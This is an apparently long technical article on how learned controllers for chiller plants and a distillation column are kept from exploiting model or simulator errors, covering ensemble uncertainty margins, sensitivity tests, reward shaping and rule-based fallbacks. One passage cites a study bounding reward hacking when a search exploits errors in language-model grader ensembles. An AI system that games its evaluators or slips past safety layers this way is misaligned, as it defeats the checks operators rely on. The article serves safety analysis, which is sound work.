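B's power prediction is so uncertain that B would not have been chosen even if it had passed the check. If the networks' predictions of B's power had agreed to within 5 kilowatts, its total would have been 385, the lowest of the three, and only the temperature margin would have ruled it out. An optimizer that penalized only uncertainty about energy would then have run the plant at a predicted 44.8°F, even though the networks' temperature predictions differed by more than the 0.2°F left before the limit.

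Caution uses more power than necessary when the predictions are right. C uses 10 kilowatts more than B, about 2.6%. With α = 2, C fails at 45.1°F and A just passes at 45.0°F, using 20 kilowatts more than B. With α = 3, nothing passes, and in BCOOLER's case control would return to the conventional program. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that penalties on uncertainty need careful tuning and may restrict exploration. Luo and colleagues did not compare different values of α. The plant and the weather kept changing, so each comparison would have needed two controllers running side by side for a long time.

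### Twenty candidates with a margin

In the earlier example, all 20 candidates would really give 45.5°F, but the model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.5°F, so at least one candidate passed the 45°F check 97% of the time.

Suppose the ensemble's disagreement is also 0.5°F, so it measures the error correctly. With α = 1, an action passes only if its prediction is 44.5°F or lower, so the model must underestimate the temperature by 1°F, or two standard deviations. That happens 2.3% of the time, compared with 16% before. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes falls from 97% to 37%. With α = 2, it would fall to about 3%.

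At BCOOLER's scale, α = 1 does little against small violations. If 100,000 independent candidates would all give 45.5°F, about 2,300 pass despite the margin. It does much more against large violations. If the candidates would all give 47°F, the chance that any passes falls from 96% to about 3%. The margin lowers the highest temperature the search can reach by half a degree, but the search can still reach any temperature below that.

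*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general limit on how much a search can gain from errors. It studies ensembles of language models that grade other models' answers, where a search picks the answer with the best average grade. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the winner's grade is expected to be too high by at most √(2*v* ln *K*), apart from a constant offset, where *K* is the number of candidates and *v* is the variance of the ensemble's average error. With a standard deviation of 0.5°F, the formula limits the expected largest underestimate to about 1.2°F for 20 candidates and 2.4°F for 100,000.

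Searching five thousand times as many candidates only doubles the margin needed, so a margin can in principle keep up with a very large search. For 100,000 independent candidates, the margin would have to be close to five standard deviations, and BCOOLER used only one. Its candidates were far from independent, so five overstates what it needed, but nobody has published an estimate of how many independent candidates the 100,000 were equivalent to.

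### When the networks agree and are wrong

All of this assumes that the networks' disagreement is as large as their error, but networks that make the same mistake do not disagree about it. Afrin and Shihab prove that the ensemble members' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all of them share, and that finding one requires an outside reference or further assumptions.

Their formulas also show what partly shared errors do to a margin. For an ensemble of *J* members whose errors each have variance *s*² and an average correlation ρ:

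- the average prediction has an error variance of *s*²(1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*);
- the expected disagreement, as a variance, is *s*²(1 − ρ)(*J* − 1)/*J*.

As ρ rises, the error grows and the disagreement shrinks. The table applies this to ten networks and the 20 forbidden candidates. It holds the error of the average prediction at 0.5°F in every row and sets the margin to the expected disagreement.

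| Correlation between the networks' errors | Disagreement (°F) | Chance that a forbidden action passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.06% |
| 0.44 | 0.5 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 86% |
| 1 | 0 | 97% |

Here the errors of networks that evaluate the same action are correlated, but the errors for the 20 actions are still independent. The model is equally wrong in each row, but the protection ranges from nearly perfect to none.

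Luo and colleagues did not report the correlation for BCOOLER. Ten networks with the same architecture, trained on the same records, probably share most of the errors that come from those records. Recalibrating a sensor could cause such errors. At one facility, the chiller sensors drifted, and their readings jumped when someone recalibrated them. In the earlier case of a chiller sensor that read 2°F too high, BCOOLER had learned that a 47°F setpoint produced 45°F water. If a technician had corrected that sensor, the same setpoint would have produced 47°F water, but all ten networks would still have relied on the old relationship. New data would have corrected them slowly, because a day adds only about 300 records to the training set. The patent's resampling would not have helped, because every resampled dataset would also have contained the old relationship.

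Disagreement among the networks also doesn't measure random variation in the outcome. BCOOLER's developers trained the networks to minimize mean squared error, which makes them predict the average outcome. Suppose the real temperature varies by 0.5°F around its average because clouds clear or shops fill up, and the sensor readings can't predict these changes. As data accumulate, the ten networks converge on the same average, so their disagreement shrinks toward zero, and the margin shrinks with it. An action with a predicted maximum of 45.0°F then passes, and the water exceeds the limit about half the time. This would be less of a problem in Google's data centers, where Luo and colleagues describe the cooling load as relatively stable, than in a commercial building, where the load varies with the number of people inside.

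### Models that ignored the actions

BCOOLER's early models shared a severe error. Their predictions of energy use often did not change at all when Luo and colleagues varied the settings in the inputs. The team had begun with less than a year of records from the conventional program (SOO), which chose many of the same settings throughout. A network could therefore predict energy use well from the weather, the load and the other sensor readings without learning anything about the settings.

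Such a model is useless for control, and the uncertainty check cannot detect this. If each network ignores the actions, its prediction is the same for all 100,000 candidates, and so are the mean and standard deviation across the networks. The limit check therefore passes every candidate or none, and the penalty cannot change the ranking. The usual accuracy score still looks fine, because the actions hardly vary in the records used to measure it either.

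The team used sensitivity tests to detect the problem. Each test took a recorded moment, changed one action while keeping every other input fixed, and compared the change in the prediction with the change engineers expected. One test started with the chillers set to 42°F and moved the setpoint by half a degree in each direction. Another switched from two running chillers to one at low load, which should save energy. Luo and colleagues collected a few dozen of these expected relationships from experts' knowledge and careful comparisons within the historical data.

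To get a single score, they averaged the absolute difference between the predicted and expected changes for each relationship, divided each average by a typical size for that relationship, and averaged the results. A network that ignores the setpoint always predicts zero change, so it scores badly even if its forecasts are accurate. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

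The team then kept only 50 of the 176 available sensor readings and chose separate inputs for different groups of predictions. Predicting a flow rate may require only the flow setpoint and a few readings near the pump, while predicting energy requires almost every action. With fewer other readings available, the networks had to use the actions to explain the data. Scores on the sensitivity tests improved substantially. The team accepted that the mean squared error sometimes got worse.

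Feature selection can cause the uncertainty check to miss unusual conditions. If such a condition shows up only in one of the 126 discarded readings, all ten networks in the ensemble will predict as though the day were normal.

The model had still not learned some relationships, such as how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, although these pumps draw a lot of power. The team eventually trained only on data from BCOOLER's own control and discarded about ten times as much data from the SOO, the fixed program. They suspected that the SOO's settings moved together so consistently that the model could not separate the pumps' effect from everything else.

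Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this can happen with any amount of data. In one of Young's constructions, a hidden coin flip determines the outcome in situation 1, but all the training data come from situation 0, where the outcomes are unrelated to the flip. More records from situation 0 teach a model nothing about situation 1, although a single record from situation 1 would settle the outcome there. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a noisy version. Their measured disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 as training went on, while the true uncertainty stayed at 0.368, because the networks had all learned the same fifty-fifty guess. Young does not discuss industrial plants, but a year of logs in which the pump count follows a fixed rule is a similar case. Running the plant with a different number of pumps would supply the missing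 kind of record.

Young also covers models with more adjustable weights than the data can determine. When such models are linear, the ensemble's disagreement in untested directions depends on the size of the random starting weights, a choice unrelated to the plant. BCOOLER's networks were not linear, but they differed from one another in only two ways, one of which was their random starting weights.

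Training on the controller's own data corrects underestimates of water temperature more reliably than overestimates. When the networks underestimate the temperature for an action, the optimizer tends to choose that action, and the next day's training data correct the mistake. When they overestimate it, the filter removes the action, even during exploration, so the mistake remains unless readings from similar actions correct it. The remaining errors should therefore be mostly overestimates, which waste energy but don't break a limit.

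The 2026 study *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* used simulated control tasks to separate a model's error into a part common to all candidate actions and a part that varies between them. The common part made up most of the mean squared error in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the varying part ranked the actions better than correcting only the common part, even though it left a larger total error. This supports the BCOOLER team's decision to trust sensitivity tests over mean squared error when choosing the cheapest action, although good sensitivity scores do not guarantee that the limits hold.

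A model that predicts every temperature 1°F too low still ranks the candidates perfectly and passes every sensitivity test, but with a 45°F limit the filter admits water at 46°F. The limit check depends on this constant offset, the part of the error that the team was willing to let grow.

### How well does disagreement track error during optimization?

Other researchers have measured whether an ensemble's disagreement is large where its error is large, mostly with simulated robots. Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that stops using a learned model's forecasts where the ensemble members differ too much. It reports that without this check, the method produced a worse controller than the one it started from. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026),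 prediction error outside the training data is typically highly correlated with this kind of uncertainty, though inaccurate uncertainty estimates often degrade performance.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that the link between networks' disagreement and their error depended strongly on where the test actions came from. Vakalis ranked the predictions of five networks that model the motion of a simulated running robot, once by disagreement and once by actual error. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orderings match, and 0 would mean they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.68 for actions from a controller trained on the task and 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, for random actions.

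An optimizer is likely to leave the conditions its model knows well, because both untapped savings and uncorrected model errors lie outside them. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* reports 2026 experiments that tested the effect using recorded steps from a simulator. For each step, the researchers searched for alternative actions that the model predicted would reach the recorded outcome more accurately than the original action. When they ran these alternatives from the same starting points, the alternatives missed the outcome on average, and the misses grew as the search moved farther from the recorded action. BCOOLER's action bound, which capped the size of each move, would have kept its search closer to its current settings and its ensemble nearer to conditions where disagreement among the models is informative.

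Vakalis tried correcting the disagreement signal by giving equal weight to distance from the training data. The combined score improved the ranking for the five networks on which Vakalis had developed it. On two other families of models it did slightly worse than disagreement alone, with correlations of 0.76 against 0.78 in one and 0.39 against 0.42 in the other. Vakalis concludes that disagreement should remain the default signal, and that any correction needs fresh validation for each kind of model.

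A developer can at least choose the threshold from evidence. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a learned controller for an electricity network that hands over to a conventional optimizer when its uncertainty is too high. The design sets the threshold with data held back from training, so that the controller hands over in a chosen share of the critical situations in those data. Luo and colleagues do not report choosing α = 1 this way. Held-back data would have been hard to use well at BCOOLER's sites, because the SOO's records contained few of the actions BCOOLER would choose, and BCOOLER's own records were so scarce that the team needed them for training.

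## How was Yokogawa's policy kept from exploiting its simulator?

Yokogawa's policy finished training in a simulator before it reached the plant, so any constraint exploitation would have come from errors in that simulator. According to Yokogawa (2022), the team built a model from the column's design information, and FKDPP learned to control that model. The simulation software, OmegaLand, came from a Yokogawa subsidiary.

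Design information describes a plant as its builders intended it, not how much deposit has since built up in the heat exchangers or how much heat escapes through wet insulation. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article that Yokogawa sponsored, describes the simulator as built with actual plant data. Both accounts can be true if the engineers took the column's structure from design documents and then adjusted the model to operating records. Neither gives a measure of how closely the simulated column followed the real one.

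Conventional controllers at Yokkaichi had failed to cope with changes in the weather, so heat loss to the outside air is probably among the most important things for the simulator to model accurately. Chervonyi and colleagues left heat losses out of DeepMind's simulated cooling plant. A column simulator that also left them out would have trained the policy without the disturbance that made the column hard to control.

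Some simulator errors do little harm, because the policy reads the real level before each move. As an invented example, suppose the level is 4 points above its target, and the policy has learned valve moves that halve the deviation at each step in the simulator. If the real valve has only 60% of the simulated effect, each step removes 30% of the deviation, and the level approaches its target more slowly. After five steps it is about 0.7 points too high, compared with 0.1 in the simulator. The level would still settle if the valve were three times as strong as simulated. At more than four times, each correction would overshoot the target by more than the deviation it was correcting, and the swings would grow. Delays in the column's response would lower this limit.

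Feedback does not keep the policy within limits it has no measurements for. Yokogawa's policy also had to use as much waste heat as possible and keep the product pure. If the simulator wrongly predicted that the butadiene would stay pure with less steam, training would favor using less. Unless the policy's inputs included a purity measurement, it could not detect the impure product and correct the steam.

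### How FKDPP learns

FKDPP builds on dynamic policy programming, which Azar, Gómez and Kappen proposed in *Dynamic Policy Programming with Function Approximation* as a way to train policies gradually. Cui's 2017 doctoral thesis at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, added the kernel part. *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018) added the factorial part.

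A policy here is a table of probabilities, one for each action in each state of the plant. In each training round, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy. The penalty is 1/η times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. A larger η weakens the penalty, so the policy can change more in each round.

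This problem has an exact solution, which Cui gives in a form equivalent to this:

πₖ₊₁(*a*|*s*) = πₖ(*a*|*s*) · exp(η *Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*)) / *Z*ₖ(*s*)

Here πₖ(*a*|*s*) is the probability of action *a* in state *s* in round *k*. *Q*ₖ(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward of the action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, and *Z*ₖ(*s*) makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a valve can close, hold or open. The current policy gives each action a probability of one third, and the actions' *Q* values are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. With η = 1, the new probabilities are 26%, 32% and 43%. With η = 0.1, they are 33%, 33% and 34%. An algorithm without the penalty would switch to opening the valve every time.

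In practice, the program stores a number called the action preference, Ψ, for each state and action, and the probability of an action is proportional to exp(ηΨ). Each round updates the preferences:

Ψₖ₊₁(*s*, *a*) = Ψₖ(*s*, *a*) + *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[*M*Ψₖ(*s*′)] − *M*Ψₖ(*s*)

In this formula, *r* is the reward, γ is a discount factor just below 1, *s*′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and *M*Ψ(*s*) is the average preference in a state, weighted by the action probabilities. The last term is the same for every action, so it does not affect their ranking. The other terms form a running total, with each round adding its latest estimate of an action's worth to the earlier ones.

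A real plant has too many possible states for a table, because its sensors give continuous readings. A kernel method stores sampled situations and estimates the preference in a new situation from the similar ones. Cui discusses a common measure of similarity, exp(−*d*²/ρ²), where *d* is the distance between two situations and ρ is a chosen width. It is 1 for identical situations, 0.37 at a distance of ρ, and about 0.0001 at 3ρ. To limit the computation, Cui's program kept only some of the samples. A robot hand learned to unscrew a bottle cap with this method, using 32 state readings and 625 possible actions.

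The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of valves. Ten valves with five options each have 9,765,625 combinations, but only 50 options if the program scores each valve separately. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) factorized the actions for this reason in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*. To handle the many sensor readings, they also replaced the full kernel with Fast-food, an approximation that takes less computation, and named this version Factorial Fast-food Dynamic Policy Programming. Factorizing saves little at Yokkaichi, since two valves with five options each would have only 25 combinations.

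The survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) classifies the 2020 algorithm as model-free, meaning that the algorithm does not fit its own model of how the plant responds. The finished policy can still be affected by model error, because the simulator that supplies the training data is itself a model.

### What the limit on policy change can and cannot do

Dynamic policy programming already limited policy changes in this way, and Cui adopted it to make learning work with few samples. Samples are hard to collect on a real robot, and a small batch gives an unreliable estimate of which actions are good. A policy that changes too much in response can become unstable or command dangerous movements. Small policy changes also keep each round's samples close to the previous round's. The samples came from the robot hand itself, so there were no simulator errors to exploit.

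In a simulator, the limit still helps with random estimation errors. Suppose opening a valve is worth 0.1 more than holding it, and each round's estimate of that difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. An algorithm that uses only the latest estimate ranks the wrong action higher 42% of the time. Over 100 rounds, FKDPP's running total favors the right action by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 if the errors are independent, so it ranks the wrong action higher only 2% of the time.

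A consistent simulator error has the opposite effect. If the simulator undervalues opening the valve by 0.2 in every round, the expected total after 100 rounds favors holding it by 10. Because averaging removes the noise but not the bias, FKDPP then prefers the wrong action 98% of the time, compared with 58% for the algorithm that uses only the latest estimate.

The limit also applies only to each round, because the penalty measures the distance from the most recent policy. In the example of the valve with three options, if the *Q* values stayed the same, the probability of opening would rise from 33% to 43% after one round and 95% after ten. BCOOLER's cap on each five-minute move had the same weakness, since many small moves could add up to a large change in a setpoint. A penalty on the distance from the operators' recorded behavior would instead pull the policy toward actions whose results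 on the real column are known, but the policy would miss some improvements that the operators had never tried.

An error bound that Cui takes over from the earlier research makes the same point formally. For policies trained by dynamic policy programming, the eventual loss compared with the best policy is at most

2γε̄ / (1 − γ)²

where ε̄ is the average error of the value estimates over all rounds. The corresponding bound for conventional methods uses the largest error that keeps occurring. If one round in every 100 has an error of 0.5 and the others have an error of 0.01, the average is about 0.015, and the bound is more than 30 times tighter. But the errors in the formula are measured against the system that produced the samples. For a policy trained in a simulator, the bound limits the distance from the best policy for the simulator.

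The limit also needs tuning. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, a later study on the same simulated process, notes that trial-and-error tuning takes up much of the time spent setting up such algorithms. It proposes a cautious update rule designed to improve the policy's performance in the simulator in every round, even when the parameters are poorly chosen.

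### A simulated chemical plant and three water tanks

The first published tests of FKDPP and its Fast-food variant used a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate monomer (VAM), an ingredient of glues and paints. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019), by a separate group that used the same simulator, describes a process with eight sections, including a reactor, an absorber and a distillation column. The plant recycles ethylene and acetic acid, so a change in one section returns to affect it later. The simulator includes ready-made malfunctions, such as a change in ethylene feed pressure. In that group's experiment, a learned controller read seven sensor values near the feed and adjusted one PID setpoint to recover from the pressure change.

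Zhu and colleagues had the larger aim of controlling the whole plant. They report that their algorithm learned a stable policy without any knowledge of the plant model and with reasonable computing resources. The policy produced more VAM and performed comparably to a state-of-the-art model-based controller. This is good evidence that the algorithm can handle many sensors and actuators, but the policy was trained and tested in the same simulator, so the results don't show how it would handle simulator error. Training on one version of the simulated plant and testing on another, with different heat losses or valve strengths, would have been more informative about Yokkaichi.

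The 2019 three-tank test used real water in a Yokogawa training apparatus. Water flows from one tank down to the next, and the controller has to hold the level in the lowest tank while the apparatus disturbs the flow at random. Yokogawa presents the experiment as showing that the algorithm is suitable for practical use. Like the column task, this one involves holding a liquid level against disturbances, and a real valve can stick or respond late in ways that a simulator omits. But the tanks have no boiling liquid, no purity requirement and no waste heat to recover, so a policy that holds the level has little to gain from a wrong prediction.

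Yokogawa emphasizes how little practice its algorithm needs. Its white paper, *Reinforcement Learning AI Drives Chemical Processing*, claims 30 learning trials for the distillation work and a settling time (the time a quantity takes to return to its target and stay there) 65% shorter than with PID control. It is unclear which equipment the 65% refers to. Both figures come from Yokogawa, which sells the product.

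If a trial is one simulated run, an algorithm that makes 30 trials has far fewer chances than one that makes millions to come across states where the simulator violates a physical law. It also has few chances to experience a flooded column or a sudden storm, which reduces the benefit of practicing failures in a simulator. The number of trials makes no difference to an error that is present in every run, such as a simulated steam valve that is too effective.

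### What the reward function can do

Unlike BCOOLER, FKDPP does not check predicted sensor readings and remove every action that might break a limit. Constraints on the level or the purity must therefore enter training mainly through the reward. Hard constraints remain a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control generally, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025).

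When Yokogawa announced the controller's formal adoption, Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who worked on FKDPP with the company, said that reward function design is the key to reinforcement learning. He said that putting process-control knowledge into the reward makes it possible to train a reliable model that runs stably all year.

The shape of the reward can reduce how much a policy exploits simulator errors near a constraint, though it cannot correct those errors. In an invented example, the target level is 50, the upper limit is 55, and each extra point of level recovers waste heat worth 0.4. If the reward has no penalty below 55 and a very large one above it, the best simulated policy holds the level just under 55. If the simulator's predictions are 1 point too low, the real level is then near 56. If the reward instead subtracts 0.1 times the squared distance from 50, the best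 simulated level is 52, and the same error puts the real level at 53. In simulation, the second policy recovers extra waste heat worth 0.8, compared with nearly 2.0 for the first.

Yokogawa's accounts of the project do not include the reward formula. The plant's staff say the policy operates within 5% of a target level, which sounds more like the second kind of reward than the first. The goal of using as much waste heat as possible pulls the other way, and the balance between the two would have depended on weights the engineers chose.

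### Comparing the policy with past operation

Before the policy could affect the real column, the team checked it against past operating data to see whether the control was stable and what the policy did during periods when problems had occurred (Yokogawa, 2022). The team then made similar checks using live data, including whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the policy's instructions.

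Checking a policy against records means giving it the sensor readings from a past moment and comparing its choice with the operator's. According to Control Global, operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes, which gives roughly 35,000 decisions a year to compare.

Records can show that a single choice is strange, but not where it would have led. If an operator closed a valve by 2% at 2:00 and the policy would have closed it by 3%, the 2:15 reading reflects the operator's 2%. A policy that always corrects slightly too little will look reasonable at each recorded moment because the operators had just brought the level back near its target, but it might let the level drift away if it controlled the column by itself.

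Periods with problems are a better test, because a simulator built from design information is least likely to reproduce the column's conditions at those times. They show whether the policy's choices become erratic when the readings are unfamiliar. But such periods are rare, and because the operators may have responded poorly, a disagreement between them and the policy does not show which was right.

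Engineers could also use the same records to test the simulator directly, by feeding it the recorded valve positions and comparing the simulated level with the recorded one. A team that adjusted its model to plant data would normally do something like this, but neither Yokogawa nor Control Global reports the result.

According to Control Global, the engineers also went back to training whenever the model's behavior was difficult to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. This helps guard against constraint exploitation, because an action that works only through a simulator error should have no physical explanation. The check is imperfect, since an engineer can invent a plausible reason for a bad action. The finished policy still made valve moves that, according to the plant's staff, people would never have thought of, so the team must have accepted unfamiliar moves when it could find a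 reason for them afterward.

Yokogawa writes that its engineers modified the model using the controller's observed behavior on the real column and ENEOS Materials' data analyses, and that the new, more stable version began operating in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown. BCOOLER's developers made such updates every day. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, however, lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown. Matsubara took this as a sign of robustness. A policy that works before and after a change to the plant does tolerate at least that much mismatch with its simulator, but the new version weakens this evidence if both statements refer to the same shutdown, which Yokogawa doesn't make clear.

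### Did the controller reject uncertain actions?

None of the accounts from Yokogawa, the plant's staff or Control Global describes a check that rejects actions based on the policy's uncertainty. The safeguards they list for the running controller are rule-based limits, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks, and the operators' ability to switch the controller off. Yokogawa may have an unreported uncertainty check, but the published algorithm does not include one. Cui's method trains a single set of preferences, so it cannot estimate uncertainty by comparing several models.

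The policy's own probabilities don't indicate whether the simulator was right. A 95% probability of opening a valve means only that opening it earned a higher reward in the simulator.

The kernel could have provided a different kind of warning. If the column is far from every stored sample, all the similarities are close to zero, so the preferences for all the actions are too, and the policy has no real basis for choosing among them. A program could detect this and return control to an operator. It would still miss most simulator errors, because the stored samples come from simulated runs, and a situation that was common in training will be close to stored samples even if the simulator got its consequences wrong.

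The published accounts of Yokogawa's controller mention only one plant model. An equivalent of Google's ensemble would be several simulators with different plausible heat losses, valve strengths and feed compositions. Engineers could discard any policy that performed well in only some of them.

### The ministries' reliability guidelines

Yokogawa reports that two leaders of the project, Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa and Masataka Masutani of the company that owned the column, had served together on the committee that drafted Japan's guidance on judging such systems. The second edition, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), came out in March 2021. The council consists of the economy ministry, the labor ministry and the fire agency.

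The guidelines address a problem described in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *プラント保安分野のAI導入促進の取り組み*, a presentation on promoting AI in plant safety. Companies had no established way to assess whether an AI system would perform as expected, so managers were unwilling to use AI on important equipment and found it hard to explain its safety to local governments and residents.

The method divides quality into three levels, which *Development of basic concept of quality management of the use of AI/ML* (河合, 小野寺 and colleagues) summarizes as quality in use, external quality and internal quality. Quality in use concerns what the whole system achieves for the plant, which for the butadiene column would be a stable level with less steam. External quality concerns what the learned component has to achieve, including how well it avoids risk. This would cover the goal in the ministries'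 case summary that the controller's outputs should stay within the equipment's safe specification. Internal quality concerns how the developers built and tested the component. It would include the range of weather and feed conditions in the simulated training runs, which is where a reviewer would look for simulator error.

The 2021 revision connected this method to the hazard reviews that chemical plants already carry out. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* names two, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In a HAZOP, a team goes through the plant and asks what would happen if, for example, a flow were too high or a level too low, and what already protects against it. Opening a valve too far has the same consequences whether a learned controller does it because of a simulator error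 or an operator does it by mistake, so the team can judge the existing protections in the same way.

The guidelines do not bind companies. The fire agency sent the revised version to prefectural fire departments as advice, with a form for recording an assessment. In 2022, Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE) proposed that developers of AI techniques not yet proven on site use that form to check themselves. For systems with site data, NITE proposed examining where the training data came from and how developers made substitutes for missing data on rare events. The question about substitutes suits Yokogawa's method, since a simulator is a way of making them.

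The ministries' summary of the revision's seven worked examples covers the Yokkaichi controller. In another example, described in Fire and Disaster Management Agency material, maintenance engineers use a model's prediction of pipe wall thickness, along with other sensor data, to decide whether to measure the pipe. According to METI slides, AI in plant safety would mainly support human judgment and responses for the time being. The published assessment of the Yokkaichi controller fits that description because it dates from the advisory stage, ten months before the 35-day run in which the policy moved the valves itself.

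## Which rules and fallbacks stood outside the learned model?

When Yokogawa's policy took direct control in January 2022, operators stopped approving each valve setting, and after that only a fixed rule, an alarm or someone watching the screen could stop a bad one. Google and the BCOOLER team had the same problem. All three systems relied on a rule-based safety layer that did not use the learned model's predictions, though many of its rules depended on sensors.

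### Google: two lists and a neutral state

Cloud software checks each action that Google's optimizer chooses against the operators' list of constraints, and the data center's local control system then checks it against its own list. Gamble and Gao call this two-layer verification.

The local check helps most when the cloud software is faulty. For example, an update might mix up two pumps and send the small one a speed meant for the large one. The cloud's check might contain the same mix-up, but the local system compares the command with the limits of the pump it controls. This protection depends on the two lists of limits having separate origins, because a mistake in a shared source document would appear in both.

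A command can be allowed by both lists and still have a bad effect, such as a pump speed that leaves the servers too warm an hour later. Google therefore monitors the plant continuously, and the system switches automatically to a "neutral state" if the controller violates the safety constraints.

Gamble and Gao do not define the neutral state. It could be the conventional on-site rules, which they list separately as the backup when the plant leaves AI control, or a set of cautious fixed settings. Fixed settings that suit the plant at 9 a.m. may provide too little cooling by noon, whereas the conventional rules keep adjusting.

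The switch to the conventional rules is gradual, to prevent sudden changes to the system. If the controller had set the water to 47°F and the rules specified 42°F, an immediate change would make the compressors ramp up hard. Lowering the setpoint by half a degree a minute would avoid this, but the water would stay warmer than the rules specified for ten minutes. Gamble and Gao give no rate, so it is not known how Google balanced gentle treatment of the equipment against quick recovery.

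Because the optimizer runs in the cloud, the plant also needs a constant connection to it. Gamble and Gao mention this connection but don't describe what happens when it fails. The equipment would presumably keep following its last command, which is harmless for five minutes, the normal interval between decisions, but less so over a summer morning as the load rises. The obvious remedy is for the local system to switch back to its own rules, which run on site, when the connection fails.

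Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands override the controller's. Every safety mechanism Google lists, except uncertainty estimation, could work without the neural networks.

### How BCOOLER lost control and got it back

At BCOOLER's two sites, the conventional program (SOO) had control by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the building management system, the software that operates the building's equipment, did not act on them until its operator flipped a switch. After that, the system still ran safety checks on each action and could change it before passing it on.

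Changing an action protects the plant, but it can mislead a controller that learns from its own records. Luo and colleagues treat the building management system as part of the environment BCOOLER learns about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the building system lowers any chiller setpoint above 46°F to 46°F. If BCOOLER chooses 50°F and the training data record that choice, the networks learn that 50°F is as safe as 46°F. If someone later removes the rule, the next 50°F setpoint will produce 50°F water. Luo and colleagues report that the software converting BCOOLER's actions into equipment commands changed several times during the experiment, but they describe no failure of this kind. Recording the setpoint the chiller received would avoid the problem.

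Control returned to the SOO automatically when a constraint was violated by more than a tolerable amount, or when BCOOLER produced no action at a step because of a bug or conflicting constraints. The developers and Trane could also each switch BCOOLER off by hand if its recommendations made them uncomfortable. Luo and colleagues state that after a manual shutdown, Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume. The same probably applied to automatic shutdowns.

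Requiring a manual restart kept BCOOLER from cycling between the same bad action and removal from control. If it had resumed automatically once the water was cold again, the same networks would have received similar readings and might have chosen the same bad action. The requirement also gave someone a reason to look for the cause. The team did use removals this way, and discovered some faulty sensor data only through close monitoring or because BCOOLER had been removed from control.

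The tolerance loosens the limit. With a limit of 45°F and a hypothetical tolerance of 1°F, a model that underestimated the temperature by 0.8°F could hold the water at 45.8°F indefinitely without triggering removal. Some tolerance is necessary because otherwise every brief fluctuation would end the session. The removal rule therefore catches only errors larger than the tolerance, and retraining has to correct the smaller ones.

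Removing the learned controller also doesn't undo its earlier effects, since warm water already in the pipes stays warm for a while. When Luo and colleagues compared BCOOLER with the SOO, they discarded the two hours of data after each handover so that one controller's effects would not count toward the other's results.

### Two valves with no automatic backup

Yokogawa's policy sends its valve settings through the plant's distributed control system (DCS). *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the learned controller runs on a separate computer, the Control AI Station, one level above the DCS. The two exchange data through OPC, a communication standard for industrial software. At Yokkaichi, the DCS is Yokogawa's CENTUM VP. Its alarms and interlocks stayed active while fixed limits constrained the policy.

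If the Control AI Station crashed, the DCS could keep running the rest of the column, but the two valves would have no controller. The plant's staff told Yokogawa that if anything went wrong, they could simply stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation. In normal operation, however, people worked these valves by hand, so Yokkaichi had to fall back on an operator, whereas Google's system and BCOOLER could hand over to another program.

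That operator probably has some time, but someone has to notice the drift. If the level drifted by 0.1 percentage points a minute, as in an earlier example, it would take 50 minutes to move 5 points. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023), Yokogawa vice president Hiroshi Tanoguchi says that the column used to need manual intervention around the clock and that with the AI "the operator did not need to do anything". This is a large part of the system's appeal, but it also means that, after more than four years of use, operators may have little recent practice at the task they would have to take over.

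Stopping the AI may also have been harder in practice than the staff's description suggests. During the 35-day run, operators called a colleague several times after seeing unfamiliar valve moves to ask whether they could stop the AI. Chemical Processing reports that the trial would count as a success only if the AI ran the column for at least 30 days. No source connects the calls with that target, but people may hesitate to use an override that would end a closely watched trial.

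In its 2022 announcement, Yokogawa mentioned planned responses to AI malfunctions and an organization to carry them out, but described neither. Before the handover, the plant's technical team checked that the policy worked correctly with the safety and alarm systems. Such a check has to cover cases where the policy's commands conflict with those systems. If an interlock closes a steam valve and the liquid level then changes, the policy may keep sending commands to open the valve. The DCS has to block them, and when the interlock clears, the valve should not jump to the last position the policy commanded.

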